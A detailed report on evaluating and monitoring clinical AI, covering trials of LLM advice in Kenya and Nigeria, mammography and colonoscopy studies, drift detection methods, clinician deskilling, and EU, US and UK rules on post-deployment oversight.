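At most 82 of the 716 unjustified decisions could have come from accepting bad advice, because only 82 alerts fell short of a safe rating. The rest, at least 634, were responses to safe advice. At most 232 of the 716 were refusals, so in at least 484 cases the officer had followed the advice at least in part. The usual mistake was probably to act on only part of a good suggestion. Physicians in the dermatology experiment also lost more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

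The panel knew only what was in the record. An officer may have left out a blood test because the patient could not pay for it, or a drug because the patient had reacted badly to it before, without writing down the reason. The review also covered only red alerts, so it did not measure how often the tool showed green when the officer had made a serious mistake. Neither the officer nor the software would catch those errors.

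### Physicians who saw the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, tested whether people who have met the patient judge an LLM's help in the same way as people who have read the notes. The study enrolled 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from an LLM. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment.

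Afterwards the physician rated the two plans, labelled A and B in random order, without being told which was which. The study randomised only the labels on the plans, not anyone's care, so it can show whether the LLM improved the plans but not whether it improved health. Until late February 2025 a software error always put the first version first, so the researchers used only the 491 later visits for the ratings.

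The health workers took the advice seriously. They changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescriptions in 54%, and after 95% of visits they said that the LLM had helped them to provide better care. The physicians saw very little improvement:

| Physicians' view of the plan | Before the LLM's comments | Change after them |
|---|---|---|
| Contained some error | 64.2% | −0.9 points (could be chance) |
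| Left out a diagnosis that needed treatment | 42.6% | none |
| Left out a needed medicine | 38.3% | −2.5 points |
| Left out needed care instructions | 41.1% | −2.2 points |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 |

Laboratory tests, which did not rely on anyone's opinion, gave similar results. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including those whose physician had not ordered them. After receiving the LLM's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

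Three academic physicians, working only from the records, rated the revised plans much more favourably than the treating physicians did. They reviewed 59 cases chosen because the treating physicians had rated the first plan poorly or had seen a big change between the two plans. The academics found errors 15.8 percentage points less often in the revised plans, while the treating physicians, rating the same patients, found a drop of 3.6 points that could have been due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more treatment. Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell whether the academics better understood the long-term risk or the treating physicians knew that particular patients were unlikely to keep to the treatment.

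In either case, both Penda studies used ratings of written notes, which are a doubtful substitute for knowledge of the patient. If physicians had also examined the Kenyan patients, they might have agreed with more of the officers' decisions to leave out parts of the advice.

The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, which averaged 3.75 per patient, but they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Missing information also weakened the LLM's advice. It improved when the researchers gave the LLM the symptoms that the physician had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

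### Patient groups, rare harms and new versions

Even MASAI, the largest of these trials, gives little information about differences between groups of patients. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved with AI at all ages and levels of breast density. For women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are the hardest to read, Diagnostic Imaging reports a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60% without. But the researchers did not record race or ethnicity, which Swedish clinics do not routinely collect for privacy reasons. Up to 35% of the population invited has an immigrant background. The trial therefore cannot answer the question that the audits of chest X-ray software raised.

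Even if ethnicity had been recorded, a group that made up a tenth of the women would have had only about 40 cancers in each arm, and the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity would have been nearly 20 percentage points. In the Penda trial, Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with age or type of illness, but only 136 patients were over 55. At the trial's average rate, about three of them would have had treatment failure.

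Rare harms are also hard to detect. In the Penda trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of the serious events to the tool. But if the tool's advice killed one patient in 5,000, it would have caused about one death among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference is not evidence that care with the tool is equally safe. Unlike the MASAI researchers, they had not set a non-inferiority margin for harm. The University of Birmingham estimates that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths.

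Software also changes faster than trials can report. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara from 2021, but its main result did not come out until 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers hardly changed, at 44.5% against 45.0%. An upgrade can therefore score better on cancers that radiologists already find without doing better on those they miss.

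Penda can replace the model behind AI Consult without changing what officers see, because the tool sends instructions to a general-purpose LLM. The trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for that time. A newer model would probably give better advice, but officers followed GPT-4o's advice in full only 19.5% of the time, and they might not follow better advice more often.

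## Monitoring AI systems in routine use

A trial tests one version of a program on one group of patients. A hospital may then use the program for years, while its scanners, its patients and the software itself change. Monitoring aims to catch this drift before it harms many people.

Few hospitals have published their experience of monitoring AI in routine use. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 studies of how clinical AI performs after development. Only some followed a program in live use, mostly in radiology and in rich countries. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own programs into radiology practice since 2019. Its team has only recently paid more attention to monitoring them and found few reports of practical experience, according to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*.

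### Diagnoses that arrive late or never

A hospital can count a program's errors only once it knows what the patients had, and it often learns this late. The NHS breast-screening studies followed women for 39 months to find the cancers that everyone had missed. If a program's sensitivity fell in January 2026, a hospital using the same method would not have a full count of that month's misses until spring 2029.

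Other patients are never diagnosed because nobody orders the test. In the example of 10,000 head scans, the program flags 90 bleeds and misses 10. Suppose the hospital confirms all 90 but learns of only 3 of the misses, because those patients came back with worse symptoms. Its records then contain 93 bleeds, and the program's sensitivity appears to be 97% instead of 90%.

If a new scanner lowers the true sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the program misses 20 of every 100 bleeds. If the hospital still learns of 30% of the misses, its records show 80 bleeds caught out of 86, or 93%. The recorded sensitivity has fallen only four points, from 97%, while the true sensitivity has fallen ten. The distortion gets worse if doctors start to trust the program and order fewer follow-up scans for patients it has cleared. If the hospital learns of only 2 of the 20 misses, the recorded sensitivity is 98%, so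 the program seems to have improved.

### How a useful program spoils its own data

Some programs predict outcomes that staff then try to prevent. Suppose a program flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without extra care. The nurses act on the warnings and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. The recorded positive predictive value is now 20% instead of 40%, the same as if the nurses had done nothing and the program had become half as good at picking patients.

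If the program were retrained on these records, it would learn that patients like these deteriorate only 20% of the time and give them lower scores. Staff would then get fewer warnings, and some patients like the 20 who had benefited would deteriorate.

Acting on a program's alert can change the outcome used to judge its accuracy. This is less of a problem for programs that look for disease already present, since treating a bleed does not change whether it was on the scan. To separate the program's accuracy from the effect of acting on its alerts, a hospital can record what staff did after each alert, or hide the output for randomly chosen patients or days. Hiding the output gives a cleaner comparison, but is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help.

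### Automated checks

Because diagnoses are late and incomplete, most automated methods look for signs of trouble that do not depend on them.

#### Incoming data

The simplest check compares the scans or records arriving now with those the hospital used to test the program. Software can count the scans that reach the program and compare their file format, scanner model and image settings, the patients' ages, and the number of blank fields. It alerts whoever runs the system when any of these moves outside its usual range.

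These checks find technical faults quickly. A check on file format could have caught the problem with the Toronto kidney program on its first day, and a daily count of scans could have shown that thousands of Aberdeen mammograms were not reaching Mia. These checks can't detect a change in the disease itself, such as a new variant of an infection that looks different on an X-ray.

Statistical tests also flag harmless changes. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years and the hospital compares two periods with 100,000 patients each, a difference of about nine weeks in average age will be statistically significant, even though it would make no practical difference to the AI program.

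#### Outputs

A hospital can also track the program's output, such as the share of scans it flags or the average score, without needing any diagnoses. This tracking led the NHS researchers to reset their cut-off during the silent run.

Tracking the number of flags works much better for detecting a rise in false alarms than a rise in missed disease. If the brain-bleed program's specificity fell from 95% to 90%, its flags would rise from 585 to 1,080 in 10,000 scans. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, its flags would drop from 585 to 575, well within ordinary variation.

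A change in the flag rate can also have more than one cause. If flags rise from 585 to 925, bleeds may have become five times as common, which would mean the program is working properly and its positive predictive value has risen to 49%. Alternatively, bleeds may be as common as before and the program's specificity may have fallen to about 92%, which would lower its positive predictive value to 10%. Someone has to review the flagged scans to find out which explanation is correct.

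#### Control charts

A control chart plots a figure over time and marks limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Suppose the hospital does 10,000 head scans a year and the program flags about 49 scans a month. The limits are usually set three standard deviations above and below the average, so a monthly count above 69 or below 28 would trigger an alarm. The fall in specificity to 90% would raise the count to about 90 in the first month, well above the upper limit.

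To monitor missed disease, a hospital has to chart confirmed cases, and a cumulative chart makes better use of them than a monthly count. The chart keeps a running score that starts at zero. If the aim is to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, each miss adds 0.69 to the score and each correctly flagged case subtracts 0.12. These changes are the natural logarithms of the result's probability at 80% sensitivity divided by its probability at 90%. The score can't go below zero, so a long run of good results doesn't hide a later decline.

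With an alarm level of 3, five misses in a row trigger the alarm, as do seven among any 22 consecutive cases. If sensitivity stays at 90%, a false alarm will occur about once every 600 cases. If it falls to 80%, the alarm will come after about 50 cases on average. A hospital that instead ran an ordinary significance test at the 5% level every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm each year.

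A control chart will be slow to show a change in performance if the hospital learns of only 30% of misses. If the program was already doing badly when the hospital set the chart's limits, poor performance will look normal.

#### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

If a program gives well-calibrated probabilities, a hospital can estimate its accuracy by adding them up. Suppose the program flags 585 scans with an average bleed probability of 15.4% and clears 9,415 with an average of 0.106%. The flagged scans should then contain about 90 bleeds and the cleared ones about 10, so the estimated sensitivity is 90%.

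The estimate remains sound when the mix of patients changes but a given score still corresponds to the same probability of disease, for example when the department starts seeing more older people and the program already scores them accurately. It fails when the scores become wrong. If a new scanner blurs small bleeds and the program gives them a probability of 0.1%, the sum will count those patients as almost certainly healthy. The estimated sensitivity could then stay at 90% while the real sensitivity falls.

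#### A second model that watches the first

Fang and colleagues at Stanford built a monitor for a program that detects brain bleeds. It counts how many of five other models agree with the program. Most earlier ways of estimating a program's uncertainty need its training data or internal settings, which vendors seldom share, but this one needs only the scan and the program's answer.

The monitor's false alerts often outweighed the gain when the main program had cleared a scan and bleeds were rare. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the monitor raises an alert on half of the missed bleeds and on 2% of the scans that the program correctly cleared:

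| | 1% of patients have a bleed | 10% of patients have a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds with an alert | 5 of 10 | 50 of 100 |
| False alerts on cleared scans | 188 | 171 |
| Alerts to check for each bleed found | 39 | 4 |

Some hospitals would accept 39 second looks to find one bleed, especially if each takes under a minute. Fang and colleagues advise setting the alert level according to local prevalence, because too many alerts make radiologists trust the monitor less. They also found that four or five models worked best. The monitor improved little with more than about a quarter of their training data, which is encouraging for hospitals with fewer labelled scans.

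A second model misses errors that it shares with the first. If small bleeds don't show up for any of the six models on images from a new scanner, all six will classify the scans as clear, and the monitor will show high confidence. Fang and colleagues also point out that uncertainty is only one thing to monitor, since poor images or flawed input can also impair a program's performance. The monitor's performance varied between patient groups, so its high confidence is less reliable for some patients than for others. All these results come from the monitor's developers, who tested it on collected scans instead of in a working department.

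### Detecting shifts and updating the model in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows how automatic detection of data shifts can lead to a model update. The study used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Its model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, based on 91 items such as blood tests and imaging reports. The researchers trained the model on data up to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020.

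Their detector works in four steps:

1. It takes a set of reference patients and a set of newer ones.
2. It runs both sets through a model and keeps only the model's output, which is easier to compare than 91 separate items.
3. It tests whether the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain.
4. It repeats the test every day on the latest 14 days of patients.

None of these steps uses the patients' outcomes. The researchers chose this combination because it was the best at finding changes they had deliberately introduced into the data.

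The detector found shifts when the patients came from nursing homes or other acute hospitals, when they were under 65, and when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. It found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, though a simple check on incoming data might have raised an alarm. It also found no shift over the whole pandemic period, but it found one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown, so checking shorter periods can reveal problems that a long average hides.

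The researchers needed the recorded deaths to find out whether the shifts had worsened the model's performance. After the changes in blood testing, the model's area under the curve fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. When they moved a model trained at community hospitals to teaching hospitals, the area under the curve fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over, but a model moved from teaching to community hospitals performed well. A hospital that buys a program therefore can't assume that good results at a different kind of hospital will carry over.

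Subasri and colleagues then found that updating the model when the detector picked up a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. Training on the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in recording deaths, gave the best results. Training on longer periods made the model forget what it had learned earlier or fit the recent data too closely.

The researchers report that during the pandemic, updating the model raised the area under the curve by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. This is hard to believe as printed. A perfect model scores 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing, yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in most of the disease groups they report. The figure may be a misprint or on a different scale, so the finding that updating helped is more credible than the size of the improvement.

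The method is promising, but it would be harder to apply to most diagnostic software. Hospitals record every death on their wards within days, so the model could be retrained quickly on complete outcomes. A program that misses bleeds or cancers would have to be retrained on the same late and incomplete diagnoses that make monitoring difficult. The update was also only simulated, with no clinician acting on the predictions, so it could not show the feedback problem that Subasri and colleagues list among the risks.

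### How many confirmed cases it takes

Automated checks can suggest that sensitivity has fallen, but proving it takes confirmed cases. Suppose a hospital knows from earlier testing that the brain-bleed program had 90% sensitivity and wants to detect a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall. It needs:

Cases = (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

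The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk, counting only falls in sensitivity, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. With 69 bleeds, the hospital would expect about 7 misses if sensitivity had not changed and about 14 if it had fallen, so it should investigate at around 12 misses.

The formula gives very different answers for smaller and larger falls:

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Scans needed at 1% prevalence |
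|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 6,900 |
| 90% to 85% | about 250 | about 25,000 |

At 10,000 scans a year, the fall to 80% would take about eight months to confirm. For a patient group that accounts for a tenth of those scans, it would take nearly seven years. Small hospitals can shorten the wait only by pooling their results, but pooling may hide a problem with one hospital's scanner.

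These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, they assume the old sensitivity is known to be 90%, but a hospital that has to measure both the old and the new sensitivity needs about 157 cases in each period. Second, they assume the hospital finds out about every bleed. If it learns of only 30% of misses, sensitivity appears to fall from 97% to 93%, and the hospital needs about 180 recorded bleeds, or roughly 21,000 scans, to detect the change.

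### What people have to check

#### Random samples of cleared cases

Hospitals can find more of a diagnostic program's misses by having someone read scans it has cleared. This matters most when software issues normal reports with no radiologist involved. Hospitals usually check quality by comparing one reader's report with another's, which is impossible when nobody reads the scan. For such software, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

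A small random sample offers little reassurance when disease is rare. Only 10 of the 9,415 cleared head scans contain a bleed, so a sample of 500 would more likely than not contain none. Finding none in 500 shows only that the true rate is probably below 3 in 500, which would still allow up to about 56 missed bleeds among all the cleared scans. To tell whether misses had doubled from 10 to 20, radiologists would have to read about 7,600 of the cleared scans, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save.

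Auditing more of the cleared scans with the highest scores can find more missed bleeds. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed bleeds are in the highest-scoring tenth of cleared scans. Reading 500 scans from that tenth would find about four bleeds, while a random sample of 500 would typically find one at most. Because the hospital has read only about half of that tenth, it must count each miss found there as nearly two when estimating the total. It should still sample some low-scoring scans, because a bleed that the program scored very low may point to the most serious fault. The auditing radiologists should not know which scans the program cleared, or they may look less carefully.

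#### Disagreements and user reports

Reviewing cases where the reader and the program disagreed takes less work, because routine use already produces them. A senior reader or a later test determines which was right. A rising number of disagreements can be an early sign of drift, but the readers may have changed rather than the software, as may have happened in the NHS silent run. This review can't find disease that both the reader and the program missed.

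Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that clinicians can spot subtle errors and setting-specific problems that automated checks miss, and that hospitals should build a way of reporting them into everyday work. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but it is plausible for errors that a clinician can see, such as a program repeatedly marking a surgical clip as a bleed.

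When disease is missed, however, the clinician may not know that anything went wrong. According to the chest X-ray article, monitoring should not rely on reports of harm, because people report few of the incidents involving medical devices. A fall in reports may also mean that staff have given up sending them. Much monitoring in practice still relies on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study of a shared monitoring service.

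### Deciding to retrain or switch off

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the results. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, found that the 25 reviews they examined regularly recommended monitoring, but that hospitals had no standard thresholds for action and no standard response. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends naming an owner for each system and setting "stop rules", conditions under which the hospital stops using it. Hospitals can agree on these more easily before installation, when nobody yet depends on the system.

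*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists five responses, to be chosen according to risk: review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw. They suit different faults:

- If the program still ranks patients correctly but its scores have moved, the hospital can recalibrate it or change the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to reduce false alarms will cost some sensitivity.
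- If it no longer tells sick patients from healthy ones, a new cut-off won't help, and the developer has to repair or retrain it.
- If it fails only on one scanner or in one group of patients, the hospital can restrict it to the others. This protects patients from bad advice, but a group excluded from a useful program loses its benefits.
- If the cause is unknown and the errors could be serious, the hospital should switch the program off while it investigates.

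Retraining produces a new program, so the old accuracy figures no longer apply. The safest course is to run the new program silently again. Hospitals usually can't retrain a commercial product themselves. Subasri and colleagues note that regulators have not clearly defined which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorisation.

Switching off an AI system may not be safe if clinicians can no longer do the work as well as they did before it was introduced.

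### Monitoring the clinicians

Hospitals can monitor clinicians with much of the same data. The governance review lists override rates and user response times among the things to track. An override rate can't show whether the overrides were right, but a sudden change in it is worth investigating. If a radiologist who used to dismiss 80% of false alarms now dismisses 50%, she may be checking less. Hospitals can also compare clinicians' performance with and without the program.

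*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that had joined a trial of AI for finding adenomas. After the AI was introduced in late 2021, the equipment switched it on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after that, to allow for the time staff needed to get used to the AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years.

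| | Colonoscopies | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI makes clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

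The table also shows why a hospital needs to measure its clinicians' detection rate before it installs the software. If the hospital had compared only the days with AI and the days without it, it would have concluded that the AI raised detection by about three points. Both rates were lower than the 28.4% recorded before the AI was introduced, although the difference between that and the 25.3% with AI could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues think that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because the endoscopists in the comparison group had also been using it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without examining who did the unassisted colonoscopies in each trial.

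#### Whether the endoscopists lost skill

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that a heavier workload could also have lowered detection. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Total workload may have risen much less, however, because Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the freed capacity for diagnostic patients, the only ones the study counted.

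The suspension could also have affected the results by changing who was examined. The centres took more patients from the waiting list, and these may have been less likely to have adenomas. The second group was younger, with a median age of 59 against 62, and endoscopists found adenomas more than twice as often in patients aged 60 or over. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60. The reason for the examination was not recorded in 37% of cases.

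The groups of endoscopists with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. The rate at the centre that started highest fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Groups with unusually good results in one period tend to do less well in the next by chance alone, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the fall. Zhou adds that the study did not record how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

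The missing adenomas may also have been the less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). But they were so rare that the study could have missed a real change.

Even if using AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose an ability in three months and suggests that their habits may have changed. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who can rely on the AI to mark growths may spend less effort searching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed the study to generate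 hypotheses, not to settle the question.

#### The Norwegian trial

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 looked at what happens after a hospital takes the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because that does not require a laboratory result:

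| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, but it did not help the experienced ones. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced group, the confidence interval rules out a lasting fall of more than about five points. The trial is weaker evidence about the inexperienced group, because some of them did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the experience they all gained during the trial could have hidden a decline.

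The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish endoscopists were using AI on other days in the same weeks, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once AI is withdrawn. If so, withdrawing a program for good is less risky than having it break down for a day, when clinicians who are used to it suddenly have to work alone. But the studies also used different AI products and measures, so this explanation remains a guess. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls this a reassuring signal. However, the endoscopists may have improved for other reasons during the three years of the study.

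Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. This is sensible even if the Polish result turns out to be wrong, because the records would show whether detection had fallen. However, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist takes about 330 colonoscopies without AI, even if the earlier rate is known exactly. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 each in the three months after AI was introduced, so a hospital could notice a decline across a department long before it could tell which doctors needed help.

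## Who is assigned the monitoring: rules, hospital surveys and incident reports

Tracking a program's errors for years takes staff, data and money, and hospitals are more likely to do it if a rule requires it. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom divide the work differently among the developer, the hospital and the clinician.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main safety duties to systems it classes as high-risk. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. The vast majority of these devices need such an assessment.

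These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and it has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems on the Act's own list of sensitive uses, which includes software that sorts emergency patients, have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that EU safety law already covered, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The later date applies to nearly all diagnostic AI, but a triage tool that is not a regulated device may face the earlier one. The advice to hospitals in *The EU AI Act*, by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), to be ready by August 2026 is already out of date.

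The developer's main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online edition of the Act. Developers have to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override its output
- stop it safely.

The hospital's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must:

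- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system according to the developer's instructions
- stop using it, and tell the developer and the authorities, if it may be dangerous
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Neither article places a duty on individual clinicians. If a hospital appoints a radiologist who lacks the training or support to oversee the software, the hospital is in breach. Dennstädt and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

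The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for diagnostic software. The NHS breast-screening studies needed 39 months of follow-up to count missed cancers, so a hospital that deleted its only record of the software's output after six months could not match it with later diagnoses. The Act also requires a period that suits the system's purpose, which ought to mean years for screening, but hospitals have to decide the length themselves.

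Article 14 is also weak on automation bias, because developers only have to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A developer has no say, for example, in how many scans a hospital gives each radiologist. Awareness may not be enough either, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when an LLM's suggestions contained planted errors. The Omnibus has also relaxed the Act's training rule. Developers and hospitals previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge.

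The new duties may not apply to many programs already in use. A system on the market before August 2028 is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. But drift often comes from a new scanner or a different mix of patients, with no change to the program. An older program could therefore become less accurate without the hospital ever having to monitor it under the new duties, although device law would still require its manufacturer to do so. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which may bring in public hospitals.

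Device law could also displace parts of the Act. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing says a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI. But EU device law has no specific human oversight requirement, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*. Unless lawmakers added one, Article 14 might no longer protect patients from badly designed diagnostic software.

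The Omnibus allows hospitals to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system, but it adds no duty to look for bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to developers. The change removes a legal obstacle to audits that compare patient groups, but a hospital that has never recorded its patients' ethnicity still has no ethnicity data to analyse.

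### FDA policy and voluntary schemes in the United States

The FDA reviews image-reading software before sale and regulates the company that makes it. Some other software that advises clinicians needs no review, because Congress exempted it from device law in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. It could cover an LLM that comments on a clinician's notes, if the tool meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes one of these: the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

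The exemption therefore assumes that a clinician who can see the reasons for a recommendation can tell whether it is right. The dermatology experiment casts doubt on this, because physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a cited passage supported the LLM's wrong one.

Under a January 2026 policy, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define, according to Arnold & Porter. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that software can stay outside device law if it predicts future heart disease from established data, such as blood pressure and smoking history. Such software is a device if it uses unvalidated data or predicts an imminent event.

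*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual when revisions are more than minor. The commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. The new policy may not last, because FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, creates no legally enforceable responsibilities.

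For software that counts as a medical device, US rules require reports of harm but little measurement of accuracy. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths linked to a device to the FDA, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual clinicians can report problems voluntarily. The FDA does not require hospitals to measure a program's sensitivity after installing it. In September 2025 it asked the public how to evaluate the performance of AI devices in real use, and it returned to the question in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI.

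In the meantime, professional and accrediting bodies have set up voluntary schemes, including the American College of Radiology's practice parameter and registry. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025 that recommends ongoing quality checks and assessments of bias.

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, describes a division of labour in which the FDA or national laboratories can do some of the checking centrally and the hospital can do some locally, but a large amount is left to the clinician in the room with the patient.

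### The UK regulator and the radiologists' guidance

The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gives manufacturers the main legal duty to monitor their devices after sale. Regulations for Great Britain strengthened this duty in June 2025. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare.

Hospitals have a more limited legal duty. Since October 2024 they have had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory lists the company, the product, the current version and the years of installation. It does not include accuracy, but a hospital needs to know when a software update happened to connect it with a change in results.

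The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) recommends much more. Each department should name one person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director, and then follow four steps:

1. Make the inventory, including AI that works on other kinds of image, such as MRI.
2. Decide what to monitor. The college suggests three areas: whether staff use the program as intended, whether it processes every relevant scan promptly, and whether it detects disease accurately.
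3. Collect data. Departments should compare the program's output with a reference standard, count disagreements between the program and its readers, and check its performance on different scanners.
4. Act on problems. Departments should talk to the vendor, discuss errors at learning meetings, and report incidents to the MHRA without relying on the vendor to do so.

The guidance would catch many of the faults that earlier studies found, such as the mammograms that never reached the program in Aberdeen. But its main recommendations don't set a minimum number of cases to audit or a fall in accuracy at which a department should act. A department could follow them by auditing 20 confirmed cases, which is too few to detect anything but a very large fall in sensitivity.

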